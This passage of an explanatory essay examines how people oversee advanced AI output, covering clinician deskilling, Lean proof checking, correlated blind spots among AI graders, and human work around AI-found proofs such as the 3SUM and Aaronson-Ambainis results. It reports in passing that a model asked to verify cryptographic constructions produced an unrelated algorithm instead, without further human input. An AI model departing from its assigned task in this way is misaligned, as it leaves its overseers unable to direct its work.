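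Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, calls it the first study with real-world data that might indicate such a loss of skill. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI. The patients whom doctors examined without AI after it became available may also have differed from the earlier patients. Patients' age and sex don't explain the fall, because the adjusted estimate shows a slightly larger fall than the raw one (an odds ratio of 0.69 instead of 0.73). A difference-in-differences study that included hospitals without AI would be more convincing.

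Evaluating AI output is similar to looking for a growth that nobody has pointed out. A hospital can partly make up for doctors' lost skill by leaving the AI switched on. This is harder in oversight, because evaluators need to catch what the AI system missed.

Evidence on learners points in a similar direction but is less informative about expertise. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote with ChatGPT's help were worse at recalling their own arguments. Someone who forgets an essay may still become a good judge of other people's essays. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that AI helped customer service agents by giving them relevant background information. AI assistance can evidently improve people's work while weakening what they learn from doing it, so measuring evaluators' performance while they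 use AI can't show whether they are losing skill.

### Proof checkers and AI graders

Developers may eventually need fewer evaluators, and then a smaller supply would do no harm. Mathematics has gone furthest in this direction. People needed about 20 working years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

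*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that two months later Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading the proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days. Because a proof checker can verify those lines, a mathematician who wants to know what it has verified only needs to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it.

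Those definitions come largely from an expert community. Lean's public library, mathlib, holds more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems from over 700 contributors, according to Hales. If a definition is wrong, a formal theorem could mean something other than what its readers think, and the checker would still accept the proof. The best available substitute for human judges therefore depends on people who maintain specialist knowledge in public. This is stronger evidence that oversight relies on such a community than any evidence about how evaluators are recruited, although mathlib's community is very different from Stack Overflow's.

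Checking a result also doesn't produce understanding of it. In October 2026 a model at Anthropic found a surprisingly fast method for 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it. The page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

Where no formal proof exists, people can ask other AI models to look for mistakes. The mathematician Najib Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three models and then reads it critically himself. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), he writes that the models' objections often save time, but their agreement doesn't show that the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent.

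Models checking the same work let many more mistakes through when they share a blind spot. If three models each miss 20% of mistakes independently, all three will miss only 0.8% of them. But if 10% of mistakes are of a kind none of the models can see, and they miss the rest independently so that each still misses 20% overall, all three will miss just over 10%. Adding a hundred more models with the same blind spot would hardly help, but adding a human evaluator with different weaknesses would.

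Oversight also gets harder when a model's output goes beyond what specialists know, because they can no longer spot an error by knowing the answer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Only some had Lean certificates, and hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs when Aaronson (2026) described them the next day in *The Mathocalypse*. One proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had been trying to prove for years. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model for two key properties of one component, and it assembled them from claims scattered through the text.

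This is AI-assisted evaluation at its most useful, but it still relied on an expert who knew which two properties to ask for. Acemoglu and colleagues cite several studies in which even experts misinterpreted AI recommendations, for example in radiology. Adding a human reviewer therefore helps only if that person can tell when the AI is wrong.

### What people added to two machine-made proofs

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and computer scientists long assumed that nobody could do substantially better. They used this assumption, the 3SUM hypothesis, to argue that many other problems were hard too. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted it with an algorithm that an internal Anthropic model had discovered. An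 employee had asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. It produced the algorithm instead, without further human input, and Anthropic took the result to Alman and Vassilevska Williams.

The new method takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers, that saves about 1% before counting any extra overhead, so the result matters for its consequences. Alman and Vassilevska Williams did much of their work on those consequences. They replaced the model's own way of connecting the algorithm to a central problem in the field with connections that other researchers had already published. Researchers had built these connections to show that problems were hard, but combined with the new algorithm, the connections give faster ways to solve many of those problems.

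The two researchers also extended the algorithm to answer queries that arrive one at a time, and used this version to disprove three more conjectures in certain cases. They then worked out which published claims had lost their support, including one that a method for updating the attention calculations in AI models was as fast as possible. They also listed surviving hypotheses that could replace the old ones.

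After the researchers had finished the paper, Anthropic used a model to certify its main results in Lean. The certificate alone would have established that the algorithm worked, but not that a theorem about data structures elsewhere in the literature now needed a new justification, because nobody had given the checker that question. A model could probably have worked out many such consequences if someone had asked, and the researchers did use Claude to help with the writing and to check details. But they already knew the field's open questions, and they had tried a similar approach themselves, with different algebraic formulas, and failed.

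The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns how much a quantum computer can gain when its data have no pattern. Swayne (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that a research system at the company Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. The proof implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Lean checked both the theorem and the formal version of the original conjecture.

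InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the physicist Phiala Shanahan studied the formal version of the proof. Four researchers who had earlier proved a special case wrote an explanation for other specialists. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons for believing the proof, its Lean certificate and the experts who had gone through it and understood it. Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof himself.

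Experts were most useful in explaining what the theorem means. One computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the proof rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. The proof doesn't affect Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers, which exploits a repeating pattern. Lean would have certified the same theorem even if everyone had misinterpreted it.

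Both cases are evidence that oversight needs people with deep knowledge, even when a program has confirmed every step, but neither is evidence that online communities produce those people. Alman and Vassilevska Williams work at Columbia and MIT, and the four researchers who explained the Aaronson-Ambainis proof are at MIT and Stanford.

### Judgments that no checker covers

A proof checker needs a precise statement, but much of oversight begins with a vague one. For example, a hospital may want to know whether a chatbot's advice is safe, which depends on what patients leave out when they describe their symptoms. When a model fails a test, somebody has to decide whether the model was wrong or the question was badly written. A program can rerun the test, but that won't show that the test measured the wrong thing.

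Scoring guides let a few experts do much of this evaluation. A doctor might spend a day listing what a good answer about chest pain must include, and an AI grader could then apply the list to 10,000 answers. This costs far less than having doctors read every answer. But an omission in the list affects all 10,000 grades, so developers who rely on scoring guides need fewer evaluators but better ones. These evaluators are harder to replace, and a speciality may have only a handful of them.

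Mathematicians have begun to discuss how to maintain this ability. In *AI and Mathematics*, Juhász (2026) argues for preserving people's capacity to understand and explore mathematics, rather than preserving unsolved problems for them to work on. If he is right, students should still learn to follow and question proofs that a machine could write for them. That would take time and money, because students who practise on solved problems produce nothing anyone can sell.

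A new public community, ProofForum, may help. Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, set it up so that mathematicians can examine, discuss, correct and eventually validate AI-generated proofs. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, argues that existing journals were not designed for the amount of mathematics that AI may produce. The site could give newcomers practice in judging AI output and leave a public record of who does it well, which private marketplaces don't. It still needs enough experts willing to read machine-written proofs unpaid, while companies will pay some of them hundreds of dollars an hour for similar work.
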